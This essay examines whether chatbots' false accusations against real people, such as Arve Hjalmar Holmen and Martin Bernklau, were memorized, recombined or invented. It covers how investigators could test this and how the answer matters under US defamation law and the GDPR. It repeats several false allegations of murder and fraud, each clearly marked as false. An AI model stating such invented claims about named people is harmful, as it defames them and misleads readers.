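# Telling memorized allegations from invented ones in what language models say about people

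## Where can a damaging claim about a person come from?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes generate claims that a real, named person committed a crime or some other wrong. Such a claim may repeat text from the model's training data, combine pieces of several texts, come from a web page that the system fetched just before answering, or have no source. Readers usually cannot tell which. The case of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, shows how much outsiders can learn about the source of such a claim.

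### The Holmen case

According to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, Holmen typed "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" into ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, in August 2024. The answer falsely stated that he had been convicted of murdering two of his sons. Nobody has ever accused him of any crime. But the answer correctly gave his home town, Trondheim, and his number of children, three, all boys. It also gave roughly the right age gap between two of them.

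noyb (2025), a privacy organisation in Vienna, took up his case and on 20 March 2025 filed a complaint with Datatilsynet, the Norwegian data protection authority. It relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law, which obliges companies to keep the personal data they process accurate. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and to "fine-tune" the model, that is, to train it further until it gives accurate results about Holmen. It also asked for a temporary restriction on the processing of his data during the investigation, and it suggested a fine. Holmen had already complained to OpenAI himself and had received a template reply. OpenAI told reporters that it was still reviewing the complaint, and that the answer came from a version of ChatGPT to which it had since added online search.

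noyb had argued at length that Norway should keep the case, because it regarded OpenAI's Dublin office as a sales operation with no real power over the model. The case went to Ireland's Data Protection Commission all the same, as Jansen and Meyerdierks (2026), in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, confirm. In late November 2026, twenty months after the filing, noyb still listed the complaint as pending. The last entry in its log of the case dates from 30 June 2025.

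Nobody outside OpenAI has established where the answer came from. A noyb spokesperson said in TechCrunch's *ChatGPT hit with privacy complaint over defamatory hallucinations* (2025) that the group had looked for a mix-up with another person and searched newspaper archives, but found no explanation. This makes a news report a less likely source, but it is only weak evidence against a forum post or other obscure page, since OpenAI trains on many kinds of publicly available internet text.

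A damaging claim may also come from the conversation itself. Holmen had made several searches that day, including one for his brother, and noyb told the BBC that these had produced "multiple different stories that were all incorrect". It conceded that the searches could have influenced the answer about his children. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* points out that noyb released a screenshot of only that answer, not the rest of the chat. If Holmen had mentioned his sons earlier in the chat, that would explain the correct details. noyb also said that ChatGPT's memory function, which carries over details from past chats, was off. It said other accounts could reproduce the false answer, but shared no evidence of this.

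Later attempts to repeat the result failed. The Decoder tried five chatbots, including ChatGPT, and none produced the allegation. TechCrunch got one reply stating that no information on Holmen was found and another that called him a musician and songwriter and gave an album title. OpenAI had changed the system by then, so these failures reveal little about the version Holmen used.

The remaining place to check is OpenAI's own records. noyb says the company does not answer access requests, but it did answer one from another person. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), OpenAI said that its training data is not indexed by person, and that it could search for a specific identifier such as an email address but would not find every mention of someone that way. It searched for that person's email address and found nothing. Searching for Holmen's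 email address would reveal little about what the training data contains about his family.

### The possible origins

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers train it in stages, adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until it predicts the next token of a text well. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes the data behind its OLMo models, so the amount of text used at each stage is public for at least one model family. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports 4,575 billion tokens in pre-training, 34 billion in a further stage called mid-training, and 1.6 billion in post-training, which turns the text predictor into an assistant. Together, these tokens make up the training corpus. An allegation can enter at any stage, including post-training, which accounts for less than 0.05 percent of the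 tokens.

In the simplest case, the model repeats a text it was trained on. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) calls it verbatim memorization when a model exactly reproduces a run of training tokens, and tests for it by giving the model the first part of a training text and checking whether it generates the rest.

But very often a model learns what a text asserts without memorizing its wording. Kirchenbauer and colleagues call this factual memorization. They wrote documents about events that never happened, trained models on them, and then asked questions about the events. Models learned the facts least well from bare lists and better from varied documents such as news articles and blog posts. Ai2 describes a similar result from experiments in which researchers injected new facts into partly trained Olmo models. The models quickly memorized and quickly forgot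 facts repeated in exactly the same words, but forgot paraphrased facts more slowly. If this carries over to allegations, a model is most likely to retain a story that many people have retold in their own words, and for such a story no single matching sentence exists.

A claim is memorized if the model states it because the training corpus contained text asserting it, whether the model reproduces that text's wording or only its content.

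A recombined claim is a false claim built from real details. Microsoft's Copilot presented Martin Bernklau, a German court reporter, as the perpetrator of crimes he had written about. The crimes were real and his name appeared alongside them, but he had not committed them.

An invented claim, or confabulation, is not based on any particular source. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives a harmless example in which a user asks about a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist and the model describes its collection of novels. Models produce such answers because training rewards plausible continuations whether or not a source supports them. Invented claims can be hard to distinguish from recombined ones. The false answer about Holmen reads like a newspaper's summary of a crime, and TechCrunch speculated that the training data held many stories of parents who killed their children. The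 claim is recombined if the model attached Holmen's name to one particular case, and invented if it drew only on the general pattern of such stories. A screenshot of the answer would look the same either way.

Post-training complicates the distinction between memorized and invented claims because much of its text comes from models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes distillation, in which a developer trains a model on output from a stronger "teacher" or from the model itself. If that output contains an invented allegation, the model trained on it has seen text asserting the claim. For that model the claim is memorized, even though no human wrote it and a web search would find nothing. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) notes that ChatGPT by default feeds user data back into training, so a false answer in a user's chat could also become training text for a later model. *Distillation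 Traps and Guards* (2026) hypothesizes that rewarding correct final answers in post-training may amplify guessing, and that distillation may pass on the overconfidence. The student model would then inherit a tendency to invent claims, rather than any particular claim.

Finally, the claim may come from text in the model's input. The user may have typed it, an earlier answer in the same chat may have contained it, a memory function may have stored it, or the system may have fetched it from the web or a file, a step called retrieval. The answer sometimes reveals this source. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that when the unmodified model went along with a false fact in its prompt, it almost always named the prompt as the source. Versions fine-tuned to act on such facts cited the prompt less often and stated some of the false facts as established knowledge.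 An answer that names no source is therefore weak evidence that nobody supplied the claim.

*MemGuard* (2026), a study of assistants with long-term memory, counts an invented answer as traceable if any retrieved item, however tangential, could plausibly have led to it. A passing remark about three sons would meet this standard. The standard is so loose that many pure inventions will also appear to have a source.

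### One answer, several statements

The statements in the answer about Holmen may have different origins, so anyone who wants to test the answer must first separate them.

Researchers already check long answers this way, splitting a text into single statements and verifying each one. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) point out in *TriQua* that short statements lose context, while longer ones combine several claims that can be wrong separately. One of their examples is the sentence that France, as of 2026, has 64.5 million people excluding overseas departments. TriQua stores a core of subject, relation and object (France, has population of, 64.5 million) and attaches the year and the exclusion as separate qualifiers, each of which can be right or wrong. On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, its scores correlated at about 0.9 with human judgments of accuracy. Everyone in that set had a Wikipedia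 article to check against, which a private citizen will not have.

A statement must also be understandable without the surrounding text and mean the same thing alone as it does in context, according to *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025). "He received the maximum sentence" fails because it doesn't identify the person or the offence.

Applied to Holmen, the exercise gives something like this:

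| Statement in the answer | Is it true? | Origins still open |
|---|---|---|
| His home town is Trondheim | Yes | A text about him, an earlier message in the chat, a guess prompted by a Norwegian name |
| He has three sons | Yes | A text about him, an earlier message in the chat, chance |
| Two of the sons are a certain number of years apart | Nearly | As above, with chance a stronger candidate |
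| He is a convicted murderer | No | Invention, another person's case joined to his name, a false story from earlier in the chat, an unknown text |
| Norway's maximum prison sentence is 21 years | Yes, for murder | Very probably memorized, since many texts on Norwegian law assert it |

Testing the whole answer at once would mix these up. A strong sign of memorization could come entirely from the sentence about Norwegian law, in which case it wouldn't show whether the accusation was memorized.

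### Origin and truth

Whether a detail is true, as shown in the table's middle column, does not settle whether it came from training data or was invented, as shown in the last. Bang and colleagues argue that truth and hallucination are separate questions. They judge truth by comparing a statement with the world, and hallucination by comparing it with the training data and the text in the prompt. A model whose training data ends in September 2023 will name Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, which is false after the 2024 Paris games but agrees with the training data. A model given a document that places the 2024 games on Mars, and asked where the document places them, may answer Paris, which is true but has no support in the document.

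Knowing whether a model memorized or invented an accusation does not settle whether it is true. A model can memorize a false and malicious rumour from a forum, and a model that invents a home town for a Norwegian will sometimes name the right one. Holmen thought ChatGPT had accurate information about him because it got the age gap between his sons nearly right. He may be correct, but the age gap alone is not enough to show it.

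Jansen and Meyerdierks write that hallucinations "are not reproductions of incorrect training data". This works as a definition, but applying it to a particular case requires showing that the false statement was not in the training data, and nobody has shown that in Holmen's case. Much of the research on hallucination has the same gap. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) observes that popular question sets measure correctness, but researchers generally do not establish that the model's pre-training data contains the answers. A detector that scores well on such a set can spot errors, but some of those errors may have been memorized from the training data.

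Whether a claim was memorized or invented affects remedies as well as liability. noyb fears that the model may still contain the false information despite the new web search. That fear is reasonable if the model memorized the claim, but if the model invented it, there may be no stored copy to delete, only a tendency to produce similar claims when the person's name comes up.

### What an investigator can see and measure

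Holmen, noyb and the journalists could see only the model's answers. They could repeat a question, vary its wording and compare the results, as long as OpenAI kept the same version running.

Some providers also return log-probabilities. At each step a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these numbers. Because the product soon becomes tiny, researchers add up logarithms instead:

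log p(text) = log p(token 1) + log p(token 2 | token 1) + log p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) + …

Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9 have a joint probability of 0.045 and a log-probability of about −3.1. A log-probability closer to zero means that the text is more predictable to the model. Both memorization and ordinary fluency can make text predictable. For example, any competent model gives the token for Trondheim a high probability after "the Norwegian city of".

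With the weights, an investigator can run the model privately, keep the version fixed, compute log-probabilities for any text and examine internal states. Many companies publish weights, but far fewer publish the training corpus, and without it nobody can look up directly whether an allegation was there. OpenAI has no index by person, but a training corpus can be made searchable. Liu, Blanton and colleagues search the full OLMo corpus for exact matches to an answer in about four and a half seconds. An investigator can also use the record of the conversation, with every message, stored memory and fetched page. This record is easy to keep, and for supplied text it matters more than the weights.

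Whatever access a tester has to the model, most tests produce a number to judge against a threshold, and setting that threshold requires a comparison. A matched control is a text or name like the one under test but known to be absent from training. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used invented documents that they had held back from training as controls. Their models completed almost none of these word for word at any point in training, so a correct completion of a document from the training set was good evidence of memorization. For Holmen, one could pair the same accusation with the names of other private Norwegians, in a closed experiment, and check whether the model assigns it a lower probability.

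Controls give a test's false-positive rate, which is how often it flags text as being in the training data when it was not. Suppose a test flags 60 of every 100 memorized claims and 5 of every 100 others. Its false-positive rate is 5 percent. The likelihood ratio of a flag is 60 divided by 5, or 12, which means a flag is 12 times as probable if the claim was memorized as if it was not.

A ratio of 12 multiplies the odds of memorization that held before the test, so a flag is not proof by itself. If other evidence put those odds at 1 to 99, a flag raises them to 12 to 99, a probability of about 11 percent. If the odds were even, the same flag raises the probability to 92 percent. The absence of a flag has a ratio of 40 to 95, about 0.42, which cuts the odds by more than half but does not rule out memorization. These figures hold only for claims that resemble the controls. A false-positive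 rate measured on encyclopedia articles may be badly wrong for a sentence about a man in Trondheim whom no encyclopedia mentions.

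## Why does the origin of the claim matter in law?

Finding out whether a claim was memorized or invented is worth the expense in a lawsuit only if a legal rule depends on the answer. In American defamation law, the answer bears heavily on whether the company has immunity for other people's words, and less directly on whether it was at fault. In European data protection law, it hardly affects whether a false statement is unlawful, but it does affect what a person can make a company disclose or delete.

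### Immunity for other people's words

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US statute, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider". It defines a content provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. A website that hosts a user's libellous post is therefore immune, while a newspaper that prints the same text as a letter is not. The subject of a chatbot's false accusation has no claim against the company if the accusation is somebody else's information, but the company loses this immunity if its system helped to create the accusation.

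In the 2023 post *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, the American law professor Eugene Volokh starts from the courts' test, under which a service loses immunity if it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. A program that produces an accusation from texts containing no such accusation has contributed the unlawful part itself. Volokh argues that this is so even if all the model's words derive from text that other people wrote. He gives the example of a blogger, who keeps the immunity if he copies someone's post onto his own blog but loses it if he takes single words from many web pages and arranges them into a new libel.

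The second blogger did much like what a model does when it produces a recombined claim. The parts of such a claim come from outside sources, but the model supplies the false link that makes it libellous. For Section 230, recombined claims therefore belong with invented ones. Memorized claims may be treated differently. Volokh accepts in a footnote, citing the legal scholar Derek Bambauer, that a program may still be immune if it accurately restates or summarizes its training data, even in different words. A plaintiff therefore can't defeat the defence just by proving that no training document contains the chatbot's sentence, since some document may make the same claim in other words.

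The restatement must be accurate. Suppose the training corpus contains a report that a jury acquitted a man of fraud, and the model states that he committed fraud. A search would find his name, the offence and the court, so a careless expert might call the claim memorized, even though it appears in no document. The text must also come from someone other than the developer. If one of the developer's earlier models wrote the accusation, the developer would be claiming immunity for something its own system composed.

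Jess Miers, a technology lawyer, argues for wider immunity in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools*. She compares ChatGPT to a search engine. American courts have held search engines immune for the snippets they generate under each result and for the search terms they suggest, including terms that linked a man's name with crime. Miers argues that a chatbot likewise only rearranges third-party material at a user's request, and that it remains a neutral tool unless the developer builds unlawful answers into it. She adds that without immunity, small developers could not afford the litigation, and hostile users could deliberately prompt a model to produce a libel and then sue over it. Miers disagrees with the two legislators who wrote Section 230, who have suggested that it does not cover generative AI.

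If courts accepted Miers's view, the origin of a claim would hardly matter, because even an invented accusation would count as third-party content. But an invented accusation, unlike a snippet, doesn't reproduce text that exists on some page. In a reply to a reader below the article, Miers said that the "remixing" argument wasn't the strongest, and that the better one treats the user who wrote the query as the creator of the content. That argument works well against someone who coaxes a model into a libel, but badly against Holmen, who by his account typed only a question containing his own name.

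Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, argue that a company's immunity depends on how its system generates text. They analyse four designs: a bare model, a system that outputs only quotations, one that retrieves documents and writes from them, and one trained further on human feedback. By the logic of the snippet cases, the quotation-only system has the best claim to immunity. A bare model can go well beyond its sources. ChatGPT 3.5 falsely stated that Lemley himself had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets, and they suggest this may be because he has written academic articles on the subject. Further training on human feedback adds the company's own choices, which makes it harder to attribute the answer to someone else.

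They oppose both broad immunity and broad liability, and want the law to encourage specific investments in making models more trustworthy. A court that follows their approach will need evidence about the system as well as the claim. Awkwardly, their approach gives the strongest claim to immunity to the design that would repeat a malicious forum post most faithfully.

So far the companies have not relied on Section 230 where one might expect them to. OpenAI did not raise it in its motion for summary judgment in *Walters*, nor did Google in its motion to dismiss in *Starbuck* (both cases are described below). In a discussion recorded in July 2026, Volokh and the law professor Jane Bambauer (2026) still held that the section does not protect AI-generated content.

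### Repeating a libel

Under the common law, someone who repeats a libel is liable as if they had originated it, so having a source is rarely an excuse. A newspaper that prints "a neighbour says he stole the money" must be ready to defend the claim that he stole the money. A company without Section 230 immunity therefore gains little by proving that its model memorized the accusation.

American states generally protect fair and accurate reports of court proceedings, so a model's correct summary of a real indictment may be privileged even if the charge later fails. The privilege does not cover an indictment the model invented.

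A company might also compare itself to a bookshop, which is liable for defamatory text it sells only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the text is defamatory. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, Volokh concludes that AI companies should be at least as liable as bookshops, because they create the programs that create the false statements. Even under the bookshop standard, they would be liable if someone told them about the libel and they failed to take reasonable steps against it. The comparison fits a memorized claim better than an invented one, since a bookshop does not write the books it sells, but that difference matters much less after a complaint.

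### Fault

A public figure who sues for libel in the United States must prove actual malice, meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A private person usually has to prove only negligence. Both standards concern what people at the company being sued knew or should have done.

Until someone complains to the company about a false claim, the claim's origin makes little difference to actual malice. Volokh thinks a company is highly unlikely to know, when designing a model, that the model will defame a particular person. This applies both to a memorized claim, which is buried among trillions of training tokens, and to an invented one, which does not exist until a user asks a question.

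The origin of a claim can make a large difference after someone complains about it. Volokh gives the example of a man he calls R.R., about whom a chatbot reported a federal prosecution that never happened, with quotations attributed to real publications. R.R. can tell the company that the quotations are not in those publications and that no record of a prosecution exists, and an employee can check both with ordinary searches. If the company then lets its system keep producing the accusation, the company acts with knowledge or recklessness. Volokh suggests a filter that compares each finished answer with a list of blocked assertions. He concedes that the filter would miss some rewordings and block some innocent mentions, but he asks only for reasonable steps.

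He takes a different view of an allegation that a credible source really made and its subject disputes. If the program relays it accurately, he is inclined to think the company should not have to investigate who is right. Quotations that appear neither in the training data nor anywhere online are the clearest case for liability in his scheme, because the company can show they are false by searching, without judging anyone's credibility. Many real cases will fall between these two. A memorized rumour from an anonymous forum has a source, but hardly a credible one, and an invented accusation without quotation marks gives the company no exact words to search for.

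Volokh's approach to negligence borrows from the law on defective products, where a plaintiff points to a reasonable precaution that the manufacturer left out. The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* restates the main precaution he proposes, a duty to check that any quotation the program gives exists in the training data. In many of his tests, most of the quotations were wrong. If checking proves infeasible, the program could stop using quotation marks outside fiction and hypotheticals. It could also recheck its accusations before displaying them. ChatGPT-4 once falsely said that a real professor had been accused of plagiarism, then withdrew the claim as soon as Volokh asked for details.

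The quotation check looks feasible, given how fast Liu, Blanton and colleagues can search the OLMo corpus. But it would stop only invented quotations. A genuine quotation from a malicious post would pass. A judge's real words about one defendant would also pass if the model attached them to another, unless the check also compared the names.

### *Walters v. OpenAI*

The first American defamation suit against an AI developer over an invented accusation ended without a ruling on where the accusation came from. On 3 May 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl wanted a summary of a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had filed that day against Washington State's attorney general. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), he first pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and received an accurate summary. In a second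 chat, he supplied only a web address. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the address, but after he made further attempts, it falsely stated that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money.

There is unusually good evidence that the model did not get this claim from the complaint. The version Riehl used had no internet connection and limited knowledge of events after 2021, so neither retrieval nor training could have supplied a document filed that day. Riehl and Walters later tried to reproduce the error, and OpenAI told the court there was no evidence that it ever recurred. OpenAI also called the output a mistake. It is still unclear whether the model invented the claim entirely or recombined details from its training data. Walters acted as a spokesperson for the foundation, so the training data may well have mentioned the two together.

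Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025 on three grounds. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, sets them out and quotes her order at length. The first ground was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. OpenAI had repeatedly warned him about errors, he had seen ChatGPT produce fiction before, and its replies had stated that it could not open the link and that its knowledge cutoff was before the lawsuit began.

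The second ground was fault. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. He argued that releasing a model known to make errors was negligent in itself, and Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, or liability regardless of care. As a public figure, he also needed evidence of actual malice, and he had none. *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, quotes Cason's distinction between knowing that a model may err and knowing that "the specific challenged output itself" is probably false. The third ground was damages. Walters conceded that he had suffered none, and he had never asked for a retraction.

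None of this required Cason to decide how the model came to produce the accusation. The best evidence on origin was the knowledge cutoff, which showed that the model could not have read the lawsuit. Cason treated the cutoff as a warning to the reader, so this evidence helped the company.

Under Judge Cason's reasoning on negligence, another plaintiff might still succeed. Walters did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who described the company's efforts against such errors as industry-leading. A plaintiff who brought an expert on quotation checks would at least have the kind of evidence that Cason found missing. Her test for actual malice could also help a plaintiff if the model had memorized the accusation. Nobody can know in advance which accusation a model will invent, but an employee might know that a particular false document is in the training data. The plaintiff would have to prove that someone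 did know.

### *Starbuck v. Google*

Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 over 22 statements its AI products made about him, most of which accused him of crimes. Starbuck alleges that all of them are false, and Google does not contend that any is true. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams (2026) denied Google's motion to dismiss on 24 July 2026. At this stage, a Delaware judge accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations and asks only whether success is possible. The opinion therefore does not establish what Google's systems did or why.

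Google assumed for the purposes of the motion that AI output can be defamatory. It argued that Starbuck had not properly alleged damages, publication to other people, or actual malice, and it lost on all three.

His theory of malice rests mainly on notice. In December 2023 he complained publicly about false statements by Bard, Google's earlier chatbot. A Google employee corresponded with him and wrote in February 2024 that she had tried to help, failed and resigned. Google's legal department received written notices from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and the earliest of the 22 statements dates from 14 August. Judge Meghan Adams had not seen the notices, but found it possible that they listed the same falsehoods and reached people who could have acted. His theory is close to Volokh's argument about R.R., and it works whether the claims were memorized or invented, provided that Google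 could have blocked them.

Starbuck also relies on the chatbot's output about itself. He alleges that this output included admissions of a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike, and of giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck calls the chatbot routinely wrong about him but relies on it for the number of users. It attributed the supposed admission of bias to manipulative prompts. Adams declined to rule out either possibility before discovery, when the parties exchange evidence.

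The objection is a strong one about evidence, whether or not it belongs in a motion to dismiss. A model's description of its own design is also an output, and may be as invented as the accusations. If somebody at Google did train the system to defame Starbuck, training records and internal messages would be far better proof. The claims might then even count as memorized, because the training text would have contained them, but Google could hardly attribute them to somebody else.

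Adams comes closest to treating a claim's origin as relevant in a short remark near the end of her analysis of malice. Starbuck alleges that the system fabricated sources, and Adams notes that courts have accepted fabrication as support for a finding of malice. A reporter who makes up a source knows it, but a model can generate a nonexistent source without any employee knowing. Fabrication by a model should therefore carry less weight as evidence of malice, at least until someone tells the company.

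The 22 statements may not all have the same origin. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that six months before suing Google, Starbuck sued Meta, whose chatbot had falsely placed him at the US Capitol riot in January 2021. He later dropped that case. When Google's products made the same false claim several times in August 2025, the Meta suit had already put the accusation and his denial on the public record. A system that absorbed the accusation without the denial would have produced this output. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the possibility is a reason to test the riot claim separately from others, such as the claims about an ex-wife who does not exist.

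Adams did not follow *Walters* because Cason had ruled after discovery and on a different theory of malice. Walters had also survived a motion to dismiss, in January 2024, but lost sixteen months later. A federal judge in Illinois also declined to follow *Walters* in *Keene v. Google*. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) reports that Google's search summaries in that case cited a Wikipedia page that did not contain the false statements.

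### European data protection law

The Holmen complaint rests on the GDPR, which has no counterpart to the American rules on fault. Article 5 requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to be able to demonstrate that they do, and Article 16 entitles people to have inaccurate data corrected. The origin of a claim makes almost no difference under either article. A false claim that someone was convicted of murder is inaccurate whether it came from a forum post or the model invented it, and a company cannot defend the claim by pointing to the post. The source matters only to how the corrected version should read, since it can be accurate to say that a newspaper accused someone of a crime he did not commit.

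The origin of a claim also affects what there is to erase. Article 17 of the GDPR lets people demand deletion in certain circumstances, for example when a company has processed their data unlawfully, with an exception for freedom of expression. If the model memorized the claim, there are documents to remove from the training corpus and possibly something in the weights. If the model invented it, the request may cover only saved conversations and future output.

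Regulators also disagree with some developers about whether the weights contain personal data. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, made up of national authorities, treated a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract the data of people in the training set, or obtain it through queries, is insignificant. A memorized accusation is direct evidence against anonymity, but an invented one isn't because it was never in the training set, although the output still concerns a named person.

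Article 15 is the provision that deals most directly with where a claim came from. It lets people demand "any available information" about the source of data that a company did not collect from them. A full answer would identify the document or documents behind a memorized claim, or say that the system generated the claim and no source exists. Companies can use the word "available" to avoid giving either answer. If a company replies, as OpenAI did to the Irish regulator, that it has no index by person, the person cannot tell whether a source exists. The text of the article does not specify how hard a company must search.

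### What each side will want to prove

The incentives differ from question to question:

| Legal question | If the claim was memorized | If the claim was invented |
|---|---|---|
| Section 230 immunity | Helps the company, if someone else wrote the text and the model restated it accurately | Helps the person accused |
| Liability for repeating a libel | Helps the company only if the source was an official record | No privilege for the company |
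| Actual malice before any complaint | Helps the person accused only if employees knew about the false text | Helps the company |
| Fault after a complaint | Helps the company, if a credible source made the allegation | Helps the person accused, above all with false quotations |
| Negligent design | A quotation check would not have caught it | Helps the person accused, if a feasible check would have caught it |
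| GDPR accuracy and rectification | No difference | No difference |
| GDPR erasure | Gives the person something to have deleted | Limits the request to saved outputs and blocking |
| GDPR right to the source | Gives the person a document to ask for | Leaves the company with no source to name |

A company that operates in both the United States and Europe would have difficulty taking the same position in both places. If it proves in an American court that its model memorized the accusation from somebody's website, it would give European regulators evidence that the model holds personal data. To show that a claim was invented, an American plaintiff must show that nothing in the training corpus asserted it, but the defendant holds the corpus. Section 230 is a defence, so the company would ordinarily have to prove that someone else supplied the accusation, while the plaintiff would still have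 to prove fault.

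## How does a model come to state an allegation that no document contains?

A plaintiff who argues that a chatbot invented an accusation has to explain how a program that learns from text can state something no text asserts. Part of the explanation is statistical and applies to any model that imitates text. In other cases, the model may wrongly combine details from real documents. A model can also generate a falsehood during post-training and then learn it from its own output.

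### Facts that nothing else implies

A model has no way to work out a private person's birthday if the date is missing from its training data, because birthdays follow no pattern like those that let a model learn to spell words it has rarely seen. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, call such details arbitrary facts. They asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

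They also calculate how often this must happen. Suppose a fifth of the birthday mentions in the training data concern people whose birthday appears only once. Each of those mentions was the first for that person, so about a fifth of the mentions in further text of the same kind should concern people whose birthdays are not in the training data. A model that imitates the text will state birthdays for such people about as often as the text does. Because it has no information about their birthdays, it will pick a wrong date 364 times out of 365, so at least about a fifth of the birthdays it states will be wrong.

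The exact version of this bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99 percent, is:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here, s is the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once. E is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question (364 for birthdays), and N is the number of training examples. With 100 million examples, the second and third terms subtract about two percentage points, so a singleton rate of 20 percent implies an error rate of at least 18 percent, minus δ.

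The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from those of the text. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but it imitates the text badly, so its δ is large. Ordinary pre-training pushes δ towards zero, which makes errors unavoidable. The theorem assumes training data with no falsehoods, but real training data contains many that models can repeat, so Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates in practice.

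Unlike a birthday, a murder conviction is easy to guess correctly about. Few people have one, so a model could answer "no" whenever someone asks and almost always be right. But Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, a question with an enormous number of plausible answers, nearly all of them false. A model with no information about him will tend to produce one of the false ones. The theorem can explain why he got a false biography, but not why it contained a crime. That may depend on the kinds of text in which the full names of private Norwegians usually appear.

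ChatGPT could also have answered that it did not know him. Developers can teach models to do this in post-training, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. They propose that test instructions state a penalty for wrong answers. With a penalty of 9 points, the same guess would lose 8 points on average, so a model tuned to score well would decline to answer.

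### Why limited memory produces confident errors

Guo and Li (2026) prove in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* that the best use of a limited memory is to accept some false claims, rather than reject every claim that was not in the training data. Their proof assumes a simplified world in which the training data contains every true fact, everything else counts as false, and the model only has to tell the two apart.

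A doorman whose guest list records only initials will admit every guest, along with any stranger whose initials happen to match. Longer entries would keep out more strangers but take up more paper. In Guo and Li's theorem, the model gives each claim a confidence score between 0 and 1, and errors incur a logarithmic penalty, as they do in ordinary training. For a given amount of memory, exactly one arrangement is optimal. All facts get the same high score. Most non-facts get zero, but a fraction q of them get the same high score as the facts. The memory this requires is:

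bits per fact = log₂(1/q)

With 10 bits of memory per fact, q is 1/1,024, so the model would accept almost a thousand out of a million plausible false claims, as confidently as it accepts true ones. Reducing q to zero would take unlimited memory.

No cut-off on such a score can separate the accepted falsehoods from the facts. An expert who measured only the model's confidence would get the same reading for a memorized accusation as for one the model accepted by accident. Other evidence, such as internal signs that the model recognizes a name, might still tell them apart.

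Guo and Li tested the theorem on small models that they trained to recognize 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. The models scored some strings from outside the training set as high as the memorized ones. They stored about 12 percent more information per string than the theoretical minimum for their error rates. A larger pre-trained model, which Guo and Li fine-tuned on 10,000 identification numbers or book ISBNs, came within 14 to 22 percent of the minimum. When Guo and Li gave recalling facts more weight in training, the models also accepted more falsehoods.

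These models only scored strings as true or false, whereas a chatbot composes sentences about people. Random strings also have no meaningful connections to each other, while real names appear alongside particular places, jobs and events, so a chatbot's false claims about a person are likely to be less accidental than those in the theorem.

### The right topic and the wrong role

Martin Bernklau, the reporter whom Microsoft's Copilot falsely described as a criminal, covered trials at the Tübingen district court for decades. In a German television report available on alugha, a video translation platform, he recalls typing his name and "Tübingen" into Copilot to see how people had received his articles.

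Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer at Cardiff Metropolitan University, suggests in Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) that words for abuse, violence and fraud became the most probable ones to go with Bernklau's name because it had appeared for years on articles about these crimes. Bernklau suspects much the same. But Thorne writes only that the articles were "presumably" in the training data, and Microsoft has not published that data.

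His explanation is plausible given how models learn. Training rewards anything that improves the prediction of the next token. In an article about a fraud trial, knowing the topic helps to predict hundreds of words, while knowing who was the reporter and who was the defendant helps with only a few. Linking a name to fraud therefore improves a model's predictions much more than learning what the person had to do with it.

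The wording of the false answers also suggests recombination. One answer began by describing "the 54-year-old man named Martin Bernklau", while another gave his age as 37. The two ages could come from two real defendants but would not fit a single invented character. German newspapers usually withhold defendants' names and write of "a 54-year-old man" from some district, so the reporter's name may have been the only full name in the article that a model could attach to the defendant. Matching the answers to Bernklau's articles would test this idea, but nobody has published such a comparison.

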